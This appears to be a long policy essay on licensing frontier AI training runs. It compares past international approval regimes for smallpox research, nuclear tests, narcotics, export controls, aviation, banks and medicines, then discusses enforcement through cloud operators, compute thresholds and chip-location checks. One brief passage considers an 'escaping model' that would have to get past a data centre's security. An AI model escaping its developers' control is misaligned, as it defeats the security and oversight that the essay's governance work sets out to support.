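The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to approving individual experiments. After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, laboratories had to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to one of two approved sites, according to *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021). The two sites are now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Vector laboratory in Koltsovo, Russia.

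WHO's member governments planned to have the remaining smallpox virus destroyed in June 1999, but postponed this so that scientists could finish work on tests, drugs and vaccines. They set up an expert committee to supervise the research. They have never withdrawn the recommendation to destroy the virus, so every experiment depends on a delay that is officially temporary.

The WHO committee oversees all research on the live virus and the inspections of both sites. When the CDC or Vector wants to use live virus, it sends WHO a proposal. The committee, or a smaller group that includes poxvirus experts, either refuses permission or grants it for a stated purpose and period. The laboratory reports its results at the annual meeting and can ask for more time. The CDC scientist Hutson says in *Report on work with live variola virus* that the committee votes every year on all such work.

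For example, it approved a CDC study of mice that carried parts of a human immune system. Smallpox naturally infects only people, so researchers lacked a good small animal in which to test treatments. Moss and Smith report that the virus multiplied and spread in these mice, although the disease differed slightly from the human form.

Some proposals also need a second approval. In 2004 the committee recommended letting the two laboratories add a fluorescent marker gene to the smallpox virus to make drug tests easier, but WHO itself still had to approve the idea, Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox*. Much of the work is more routine. According to a WHO summary, all the live-virus proposals that the scientific subcommittee approved for 2013–14 extended existing projects.

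WHO can't force either laboratory to obey, so the system relies on the American and Russian governments. That reliance has failed before. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, described secret work in the 1980s to turn smallpox into a weapon, while the Soviet Union held one of the two official stocks. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the committee's influence over the CDC now depends on the US government's willingness to cooperate.

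Scientists may also be able to make the virus without access to either stock. Public databases contain about 50 smallpox genomes, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company. Moss and Smith warn that this ability could undermine any decision to destroy the existing samples. AI regulators have a similar problem because published methods can let a new developer build a dangerous model without stealing weights.

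### Nuclear experiments under the Euratom Treaty

Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty, in force since 1958, requires a member state planning "particularly dangerous experiments" on its territory to take extra health and safety measures, and to get the Commission's opinion on those measures first (European Union, *Article 34*, 2016). If the effects are liable to reach another member state, the experiment also needs the Commission's assent.

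France followed the procedure for its first nuclear tests, in the Algerian Sahara in 1960. According to the Euratom Commission's *Troisième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1960), the Commission studied French data and decided its assent was unnecessary because the tests weren't liable to affect other members. It specified extra protection for people living nearby, and France promised to take its recommendations into account. The Commission may have been wrong, because a French military map that became public decades later reportedly shows traces of fallout from the first test reaching Sicily, and Italy was a member.

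France tested weapons in Polynesia from 1966 to 1991. In 1993 a British minister told Parliament that the government knew of no Article 34 notifications about French tests in overseas territories since 1963, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates.

The article came up again in June 1995, when France announced a new series of tests. The Court of First Instance's order in *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v Commission* (1995) describes what followed.

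| Date in 1995 | France | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Announces the tests | |
| 5 September | Carries out the first test | |
| 6 September | | Can't yet say whether Article 34 applies |
| 18–29 September | Keeps inspectors out of some facilities | Sends three officials to check radiation monitoring |
| 1 October | Carries out the second test | |
| 23 October | | Decides that Article 34 doesn't apply |
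| 27 October | Carries out the third test | |

The Commission reasoned that an experiment was particularly dangerous only if it posed a "perceptible risk of significant exposure" to radiation, and that these tests did not. Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, had earlier said she regretted that France held the first test before sending the relevant documents, according to CORDIS's *Commission publishes draft report on French nuclear tests*.

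Three residents of Tahiti asked the court to suspend the Commission's decision. The court's president refused, because the decision affected them in the same way as anyone else in Polynesia. The nearest territory of another member state was Pitcairn, a British island about 800 km from the test site, but Britain did not want to invoke the treaty. The British government held that the treaty didn't apply to weapons tests at all (Hansard, 1995), and France agreed. The European Parliament thought Article 34 did cover military experiments, according to a resolution archived by PNND, a network of legislators who oppose nuclear weapons. In 2005 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a British military reactor, that the treaty doesn't cover military uses.

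Article 34 may still have had some political effect. A few hours before the Commission's president announced its conclusion to the Parliament, France cut the planned series from eight tests to six. The Independent reported that people in Strasbourg had little doubt the two decisions were linked.

The Commission neither granted nor refused assent in 1960 or 1995. It could avoid a confrontation with France by finding that the condition for using its power had not been met. An AI treaty that required approval for "particularly dangerous" training runs would let the licensing body avoid a decision in the same way. A compute threshold is less open to interpretation, since a run is either above the number or below it. The treaty would also need to forbid training from starting while the licensing body was still collecting documents, and to state whether it covered military models.

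### Limits on narcotic drugs

The International Narcotics Control Board supervises how much of each drug a country may obtain, but it doesn't approve individual projects. A UN council elects its 13 members, who serve as independent experts. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each government estimates how much of a drug, such as morphine, its hospitals and researchers will need in the coming year. The Board confirms the estimate or negotiates a change. If the Board and the government can't agree, the Board can publish its own figure. It also sets a figure for any government that doesn't file an estimate.

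Suppose a country's limit for morphine is 100 kg and it has obtained 95 kg by October. A hospital supplier there then orders another 20 kg from abroad. The exporting country's government must see an import certificate for the shipment and may not knowingly allow an export that takes the importing country over its limit. It can therefore approve only 5 kg. The importing country's government can get the rest by sending the Board a supplementary estimate and explaining why it needs more.

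If exports to a country still go over the limit, the Board can notify other governments. They must then stop shipping that drug to the country for the year, except in urgent cases, such as when the exports are essential for treating the sick. For serious breaches of the convention, the Board can recommend an embargo by a two-thirds vote of its members.

This system relies on exporting countries, so it doesn't need inspectors in every hospital. It can't stop criminals who grow opium or make fentanyl themselves. Limits can also hurt patients if a government sets its estimate too low. In 2017 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found that low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes of the roughly 300 tonnes of opioid painkillers distributed worldwide each year. Poverty and strict national laws explain much of the shortage. Governments can file higher estimates, but a country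 with few doctors may struggle to work out what it needs.

### Western exports to the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949, and it eventually had 17 members. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian technology with military uses, and each government then controlled its own exporters. A member that wanted to make an exception and allow the sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others, and any one of them could refuse.

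After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused to agree to exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989. A French or West German company could therefore lose a sale that its own government supported.

CoCom had no founding treaty and no inspectors, and some members enforced its rules less strictly than others. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, with control equipment from Kongsberg, a Norwegian company. The export papers described a simpler model that didn't need CoCom's approval. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, the US Congress imposed sanctions on both companies.

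CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. They agree on lists and exchange information, but each government decides on its own exports, without the veto that CoCom members had over each other's. That veto had depended on a shared opponent, and it never covered what members built at home, so the United States didn't need French permission to design a faster computer. International licensing of training runs would require governments to give up considerably more control than CoCom did.

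### Conditions for accepting prior approval

Four conditions might explain why governments accepted these arrangements. The table compares them with frontier AI.

| Activity | Few sites or actors? | Low commercial value when states agreed? | Common adversary? | Control of supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Yes | Yes, since nobody was mining commercially | No | No |
| Smallpox research | Yes, two laboratories | Yes | Yes, the disease | Yes, until gene synthesis weakened it |
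| Nuclear experiments in Euratom | Yes | Yes, for weapons tests | No | No |
| Narcotic drugs | No | No | Partly, the illegal trade | Yes, for legal drugs |
| Exports to the Soviet bloc | Few governments, many companies | No | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, for much advanced technology |
| Frontier AI | Yes, at a high threshold | No | Disputed | Partly, through chips |

Five cases are limited evidence, but control of supply seems to matter most once someone wants to break the rules. Seabed mining and nuclear testing had few actors and little commercial value, yet the United States and France went ahead when they had a strong enough reason. The narcotics system covers a valuable product and nearly every country, and it still limits legal trade because exporters cooperate. Low commercial value seems to do more to get governments to sign than to keep them in the system.

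#### Few sites or actors

Frontier AI meets this condition if the threshold is high, because only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the largest models. With a threshold as low as MIRI's, a licensing body would resemble the narcotics board more than the smallpox committee, but it would lack the Board's control over supply.

Each actor also matters more when there are few of them. If the United States refuses to join an AI treaty, the licensing body loses a large share of the developers it was meant to supervise, whereas the Seabed Authority can still regulate most of its contractors without American membership.

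#### Commercial value

Frontier AI fails this test because its developers already spend heavily on it. Governments now have to satisfy companies, investors and military users, which they did not have to do when they wrote most of the seabed rules.

Governments could require approval for work that nobody depends on yet, such as research that deliberately gives a model dangerous abilities in order to study them, for instance by training it on data about biological weapons. A few government laboratories could do this work, and it has little commercial value. A committee like the one for smallpox research could approve each experiment for a stated purpose and period, with inspections of the sites. This would not cover ordinary commercial training, so it would address only a small part of the risk, but governments might agree to it much sooner than to broader licensing.

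#### A common adversary

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on smallpox during the Cold War because the disease threatened both of them. Supporters of an AI treaty hope that the threat of uncontrolled AI, or of terrorists using AI, will lead the United States and China to cooperate in the same way. But governments had centuries of evidence about smallpox, while the worst AI risks are still forecasts. AI could also give either country an advantage over the other, whereas an eradicated disease offers an advantage only to a government willing to use it as a weapon.

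The CoCom version of this condition is easier to meet. The United States and its allies could require one another's consent before exporting advanced chips or model weights to China. That would be an international approval system, but China, as its target, would have no reason to submit its own training runs for approval.

#### Control of supply

Advanced chips are the best candidate for control. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A few governments could therefore copy the narcotics system, with each importing country filing an estimate of the chips it needs and exporters refusing orders above an agreed limit.

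The main difference is that patients use up morphine, while chips keep working for years. A country that imported 100,000 chips a year for four years would have up to 400,000 at the end, even if it never exceeded its annual limit. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit the total stock, which means counting the chips a country already has and checking what happens to old ones. China also makes its own AI chips, so it could continue outside the system, though probably at a higher cost.

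Chip limits would do little to control models whose weights have been published, and better training methods would make the limits less effective over time, much as gene synthesis makes the two smallpox stocks less important. Controlling the chip supply would be most useful for the largest new training runs, provided governments did so before China could produce enough advanced chips of its own.

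## How could national regulators and an international body share the decision?

A single training run can involve several countries. Suppose Tarn has its headquarters in country A, rents a data centre in country B for its run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and plans to sell access to the model in country C. Country A can fine or close the company, B can shut off the data centre, and C can keep the model out of its market. An international licensing body has none of these powers unless governments agree to act on its decisions.

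Governments could divide the decision in five main ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to Tarn's application | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Central licence | Tarn applies to the international body, which decides alone | The body |
| Double approval | A's regulator reviews it first, then the body reviews it too | Either |
| Right of objection | A's regulator approves it, and the licence stands unless the body objects within, say, 30 days | A's regulator, or the body before the deadline |
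| Jurisdictional certification | The body has already approved A's system of regulation, so A's regulator decides alone | A's regulator |
| Mutual recognition | A's regulator decides, and B and C accept its licence | A's regulator |

Double approval and a right of objection both give the national regulator and the international body a veto. They differ mainly in what happens if the international body doesn't answer. A central licence would require the body to employ enough engineers to review every run, and would require country A to let foreign officials see Tarn's methods. Under certification, the body would never read Tarn's application.

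### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for certification. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than license companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. The IAIO would probably judge results as well as statutes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, does this by checking countries against 11 outcomes.

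One version of the standards would require each country to issue separate licences for developing and deploying a frontier model (for example, one trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP), for the company that trains it, and for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 AI chips. Tarn would need the first two licences. The owner of the data centre it rents would need the third, and couldn't rent chips to an unlicensed company. A country too small to run its own inspectorate could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

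Members would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI models and specialised chips to those countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must put these restrictions into law to get its own certificate.

That condition is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions. A government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and damages relations, while every other country shares the benefit, so each waits for others to act. Under the IAIO plan, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to get the international rules changed or risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and that if one large market left, others could follow.

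The import rule looks very hard to apply to ordinary goods. If a carmaker's engineers used an uncertified model to write the software for the brakes, a customs officer could not tell that from the car. The rule would be much easier to enforce against companies that sell access to a model directly. Enforcement would also depend on the size of the offending country, because members would lose little by cutting off a small country but would lose access to most of the leading closed models by cutting off the United States.

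A country facing an import ban might also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO panels would consider how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on agreed standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks. They note that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI.

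The plan protects trade secrets better than a central licence would, because A's own officials would examine Tarn. Some secrets would still matter to the IAIO. If Tarn found a method that made training ten times as efficient, the IAIO would have good reason to lower its compute threshold, but A might not want to explain why the change was needed. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a new standard without giving the technical explanation, though they expect such advice to be less persuasive.

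The IAIO proposal compares the organisation to others that already work this way, including the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that listing countries with weak rules gets governments to change them, but much weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, which the proposal acknowledges is hard to measure.

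### How aviation checks its regulators

ICAO audits governments and leaves airlines to national regulators. Its auditors use a standard set of questions about matters such as aviation law, staff training and inspections, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The average score in audits from 2022 to 2024 was 68.67%, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The average for resolving known safety problems was only 57.14%, the lowest of the eight parts of oversight that auditors score. An AI certificate should therefore depend heavily on whether a regulator makes companies fix problems, since a country can pass a good law and then barely enforce it.

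By January 2025, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had carried out audits or related checks in 187 countries. It raises a "significant safety concern" when a government creates an immediate risk by letting an approval holder, such as an airline, keep its approval without meeting the minimum requirements. All members get the details and decide for themselves what to do.

The United States also does its own checks on whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, through the program described in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA puts a regulator that fails in Category 2. Under FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from that country can keep their existing American flights, with closer supervision, but can't add any. Airlines that don't yet fly to the United States can't start unless they lease aircraft and crew from a properly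 supervised airline. An AI treaty could include a similar exception, letting a developer from an uncertified country sell its model through a licensed company that takes responsibility for it.

The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021 and restored its top rating in September 2023, according to LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026). For more than two years, even a well-run Mexican airline couldn't add routes to the United States. After another assessment in August 2026, the FAA gave Mexico until December to fix 21 problems, The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported. Mexico keeps its top rating for now, and a final decision is expected in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

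The Mexican case shows that certification can put pressure on a government, but also that it is a blunt tool. If A's regulator approved one dangerous run, withdrawing A's certificate would punish every developer in the country. A graded penalty like the FAA's would do less damage. It could, for instance, let existing models stay on sale while blocking new ones.

### How the EU licenses banks

A company that wants to open a bank in Spain applies to the Bank of Spain. If the application doesn't meet the conditions in Spanish law, the Bank of Spain rejects it. Otherwise, it sends a draft approval to the European Central Bank (ECB), which has 10 working days to object and can extend that once by another 10. The ECB may object only if the application fails to meet the conditions in EU law. If it doesn't object in time, the draft takes effect as the ECB's own decision.

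This system combines double approval with a right of objection. Either the national regulator or the ECB can refuse a bank a licence, but the ECB is taken to consent if it doesn't object by the deadline. The ECB can meet this short deadline because its staff see the application early and work on it with their national colleagues. The ECB can also withdraw a licence. The system has covered new banks of every size in the euro area since November 2014.

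An AI version would let A's regulator do most of the review of Tarn's application and reject it without consulting anyone. The international body would focus on approvals, but it would need access to the file from the start because 10 working days is far too short to review a safety case from scratch.

### How the EU approves medicines

For many new medicines, including most cancer drugs, a company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Experts from two national regulators usually lead separate assessments. A committee with a member from every EU country has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The European Commission then makes the legal decision, and an approval is valid throughout the EU.

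The company can ask for a re-examination led by different experts. In July 2024 the committee advised against approving Leqembi, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended the drug only for patients with a lower genetic risk of these side effects. The Commission approved it in April 2025.

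An AI body could separate scientific advice from the legal decision in the same way. Its experts would judge whether Tarn's evidence was good enough, and a political council would have to publish its reasons for overruling them. Using two national teams would also help with distrust. Tarn would have to show its evidence to both American and Chinese experts, who could assess it separately.

### What a global body would lack

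EU countries accept these decisions because they already share laws, courts and a market. The ECB and national authorities apply largely the same banking rules. A bank licensed in one EU country can operate elsewhere in the EU, so each country has a reason to care how the others supervise their banks. The Court of Justice can settle disputes with rulings that bind national authorities.

A 2018 case over Silvio Berlusconi's stake in an Italian bank shows why the shared court matters. The Bank of Italy had prepared the ECB's decision to oppose the stake, and Berlusconi challenged that preparatory work in an Italian court. The Court of Justice ruled that only EU courts could review the work. Without that rule, an Italian court and an EU court could have reached opposite conclusions about the same decision.

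A global AI body would start with members that have different laws and courts that might not accept its rulings. It couldn't promise Tarn access to every member's market unless governments gave up the right to refuse a foreign model. The EU took 30 years to get from its first common rules on medicines, adopted in 1965, to the EMA, which began work in 1995.

### When A approves and C objects

The table follows Tarn's application through each arrangement.

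| Arrangement | Who files | Who can stop the run | What C can do if A approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central licence | Tarn, with the body | The body | Argue against the run before the body, whatever A thinks |
| Double approval | Tarn with A, then A with the body | A or the body | Persuade the body to refuse |
| Right of objection | Tarn with A, which informs the body | A, or the body before the deadline | Persuade the body to object in time |
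| Jurisdictional certification | Tarn with A, and the data centre's owner with B | A, or B through the data centre's licence | Ask the body to audit A, while the run continues |
| Mutual recognition | Tarn with A, which informs B and C | A | Stop recognising the licence and block sales at home |

B also matters because the weights are there during training, so a thief or an escaping model would probably have to get past B's security. The IAIO's import rule also depends on where a developer trained its model. If A had a certificate and B didn't, C would have to keep the model out even though A had licensed it properly. A treaty could avoid confusion by making A's regulator responsible for the application and requiring B's approval only for the site's security.

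C's options depend on why it objects. If it dislikes the model's answers about politics, it can solve the problem by blocking sales at home. If it fears that the model will help criminals attack its hospitals, a ban at home does little, because the criminals can use the model from somewhere else. Only the first three arrangements let C stop the run through the international body.

The EU's second route for approving medicines is a possible compromise. One country approves a drug, and others recognise the approval unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. If one objects, the countries have 60 days to agree. If they can't, the EMA's experts review the dispute and the Commission makes a binding decision. An AI treaty could similarly limit objections to listed dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

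Without a referee, countries can quickly stop recognising each other's approvals. Many countries relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the plane's second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March, the EU's aviation agency on 12 March, and the FAA only on 13 March. Grounding an aircraft protects the people who would have flown on it, but if Tarn published its weights, withdrawing recognition would not give C that protection.

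Governments have barely started on mutual recognition for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on preparatory steps, such as whether they have signed an AI cooperation agreement with another country and whether their accreditation bodies have joined international recognition schemes. These steps are useful but fall well short of accepting another country's judgement that a frontier model is safe.

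### Moving to a lenient country

If a national regulator is strict, an AI developer might move its headquarters to a country that approves almost everything. Shipowners have done something similar for decades by registering their ships abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere.

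Mutual recognition is the most vulnerable to lenient regulation, because the most lenient regulator could effectively set the standard for everyone. A central licence is the least vulnerable, provided the lenient country is a member. The vulnerability of certification depends on the quality of the audits. ICAO had to postpone ten audits and other checks between 2022 and 2024 at governments' request, and a country that wanted to attract AI companies would have good reason to ask for delays.

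EU privacy law offers one remedy. The regulator where a company has its main European office leads the case, but others can object to its draft decision. Meta's office is in Ireland, and in 2022 the Irish regulator proposed to stop Meta from sending certain data to the United States, but not to fine it. Other regulators objected, and the board that represents them all voted to overrule Ireland, so in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion. An AI treaty could give B and C the same right to take A's decision to a vote. The treaty could also make Tarn apply wherever it has its headquarters, chips or many customers, so that it would gain little by moving one of them.

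### Appeals and liability

Tarn would want to appeal against a refusal, and C might want to appeal against an approval. In the EU, a bank can ask an internal ECB panel to review an ECB decision, then go to court. A global body would need its own tribunal. Otherwise, Tarn would have to rely on courts in A, whose rulings the body could ignore.

The Law of the Sea convention created such a tribunal for the International Seabed Authority. A special chamber can hear a company's complaint that the Authority wrongly refused it a contract, if a member state sponsored the company. The judges can't replace the Authority's judgement with their own on matters the convention leaves to its discretion. A similar rule for AI would let judges check whether the licensing body followed its procedures and used the evidence, but not decide whether Tarn's model was safe. That seems sensible, since judges are no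 better than reviewers at predicting what a model will do.

It is harder to decide who pays if an approved model causes a disaster. Tarn should pay first, but the damage could exceed everything it owns. Under the seabed rules, the Authority is liable for damage from its own wrongful acts. A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed to supervise the company properly and that failure caused the damage. The judges pointed out in 2011 that this could leave some victims without compensation and suggested a trust fund.

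For AI, a fund financed by licence fees could cover part of the gap. The licensing body should not have to pay for every approval that goes wrong, because reviewers would have a strong reason to refuse everything. A's government should pay if its regulator ignored clear warnings. Under double approval, the treaty would have to state each reviewer's duties in advance, or A and the body would blame each other.

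### Military models

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They argue that companies lead frontier development, that arms control is slow, and that civilian rules would give governments practice. The aviation treaty similarly exempts military, customs and police aircraft.

Exempting military models is riskier than exempting military aircraft. An air force can't easily turn a fighter jet into an airliner, but a military model and a commercial one can have the same weights. If the international body refused Tarn's run, A's defence ministry could order the same run and later let Tarn sell the resulting model. Including military models, as Scholefield and colleagues prefer, would close this gap but require governments to open some of their most secret projects to inspection.

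A narrower exemption might be more acceptable. Country A could train a military model without a licence but would need one before giving the weights to a company or letting civilians use the model. It could also declare how many chips it reserved for military work, without saying what they were used for. Other countries could then notice if the military share suddenly doubled. These rules would not address accidents inside military laboratories.

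### Governments that own or depend on the developer

A's government may own part of Tarn or rely on its models for defence, which would give A's regulator a reason to approve runs that it would refuse a foreign rival. The United States had this problem with nuclear power because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

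Certification could require the same separation, so that the government couldn't dismiss the regulator's head for refusing a licence. Under a central licence, A's representatives could recuse themselves when the international body voted on Tarn. Recusal wouldn't work under the newer MIRI draft, which requires both the United States and China to approve each run, because excluding one would leave its rival to decide alone.

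A could also invite the IAIO to inspect Tarn even if its own regulator was capable. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that people would trust a lift less if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it. An invitation would make A's approval more credible abroad, but a government that owns a leading AI company is probably the least likely to let foreign inspectors in.

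## Could cloud providers and data centres enforce a licence?

Tarn can't train a frontier model without a data centre, so a government could enforce a licence through the centre's operator. The law would forbid operators to host a large training run unless the developer had a licence. If Tarn tried to rent 20,000 H100s without one, the operator would have to refuse.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the duties such a law could impose. Most of them resemble the duties banks already have under anti-money-laundering rules.

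| Duty | What a bank does | What an operator would do about Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Checks who the customer is and who ultimately owns the company | Checks who owns Tarn and asks for its licence |
| Keep records | Stores details of accounts and payments | Stores how many chips Tarn used and for how long |
| Report | Tells the authorities about large cash payments and suspicious activity | Tells the regulator about a run above the threshold, or about use that doesn't match Tarn's declaration |
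| Cut off violators | Freezes or closes the account | Refuses the booking or stops the run |

Operators would also help protect the weights. Heim and colleagues think a careful operator and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state's hackers.

The banks' record is mixed. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize less than 1% of laundered money. Some banks also neglect their duties to prevent money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty to this in 2024 and paid about $3 billion. Data-centre operators would have an easier job, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips and an operator could visit each of them. But they would have less room for error, because a single missed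 training run could be the dangerous one.

### What became of the idea in American law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. The rule would have let the commerce secretary restrict or ban particular customers or whole countries, according to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to National Law Review.

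i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule's scope was incoherent and that it ignored how little some providers know about their customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have finished it since. Even a finished rule would have done little to enforce a licence. Heim and colleagues pointed out that it ignored American developers and gave operators no clear duty to stop a foreign customer's run because the model might be misused later.

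The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closer to licensing data centres. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Large operators could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they met security and reporting conditions and kept most of their capacity in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

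The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring ways to check where chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Servers at known positions could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

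Customers can get round limits on where chips go by renting access to them. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy". McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, which is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

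#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

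An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,824, so this is about 758 H100s. A cluster of that size would take 38 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to perform 10²⁵.

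Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also applies if an operator takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such a customer above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

The new rule controls the chips, so the government doesn't have to prove that using a computer remotely counts as an export, which the Fable 5 shutdown left unresolved. To comply, operators will have to know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power it uses, which is much of what a licensing system would need. But the rule depends on nationality, as the Fable 5 order did, so it doesn't restrain careless American developers.

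### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that the companies already collect much of the necessary information, mostly to send bills and keep the machines running.

| The operator can usually see | The operator can't see without inspecting the customer's work |
|---|---|
| The number and type of chips | Which model is running |
| How long the customer has them | What data the customer is using |
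| Power use | Whether the customer ran a particular safety test |
| The amount of network traffic inside the cluster and to the outside | What the model can do |

The operator can calculate an upper limit on training compute from the booking alone. Tarn wants 20,000 H100s for 52 days, and each can perform at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in standard 16-bit arithmetic. The limit is therefore 20,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (4.5 × 10⁶ seconds) = 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At a realistic 40% of peak speed, training would use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator therefore knows before the run starts that Tarn could easily pass a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't reach 10²⁶ without switching to a faster number format.

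An operator could therefore enforce a compute threshold quite well, but it could do much less to enforce a capability threshold or a condition that Tarn test its model's hacking ability halfway through training. The protected areas on some chips might one day be used to prove that the test took place, but Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

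#### Training and ordinary use

A licensing body also needs to know what the chips are being used for, because a company can use the same cluster to train a new model or to serve an existing one to customers. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips run steadily together for weeks, exchanging a lot of data with one another and very little with the outside world. When a company serves a model to customers, smaller groups of chips handle separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand.

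Software can learn such patterns. Researchers used a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs to train a program that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. A real operator would face a messier problem, and even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose an operator hosts 2,000 large jobs a year and 10 of them need a licence. A program that was wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of those, but it would also flag about 100 jobs that don't need a licence, so more than nine in ten alerts would be false.

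Heim and colleagues therefore propose asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations with the software, and investigating any discrepancies. The patterns will also change as methods do. Reinforcement learning already makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training generating answers. Scher and Thiergart expect outside measurements such as power use to be unreliable against a government trying to hide something.

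They prefer a physical limit. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. The inspector would then check the cables instead of guessing what the chips are being used for. This would suit a data centre that only runs existing models, but it wouldn't work for one that hosts licensed training.

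### The limit of 16 chips

Duties on cloud companies don't affect a developer that puts its own cluster in an ordinary building. The newer MIRI draft would therefore ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored sites. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites. They would then update a register of the clusters every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

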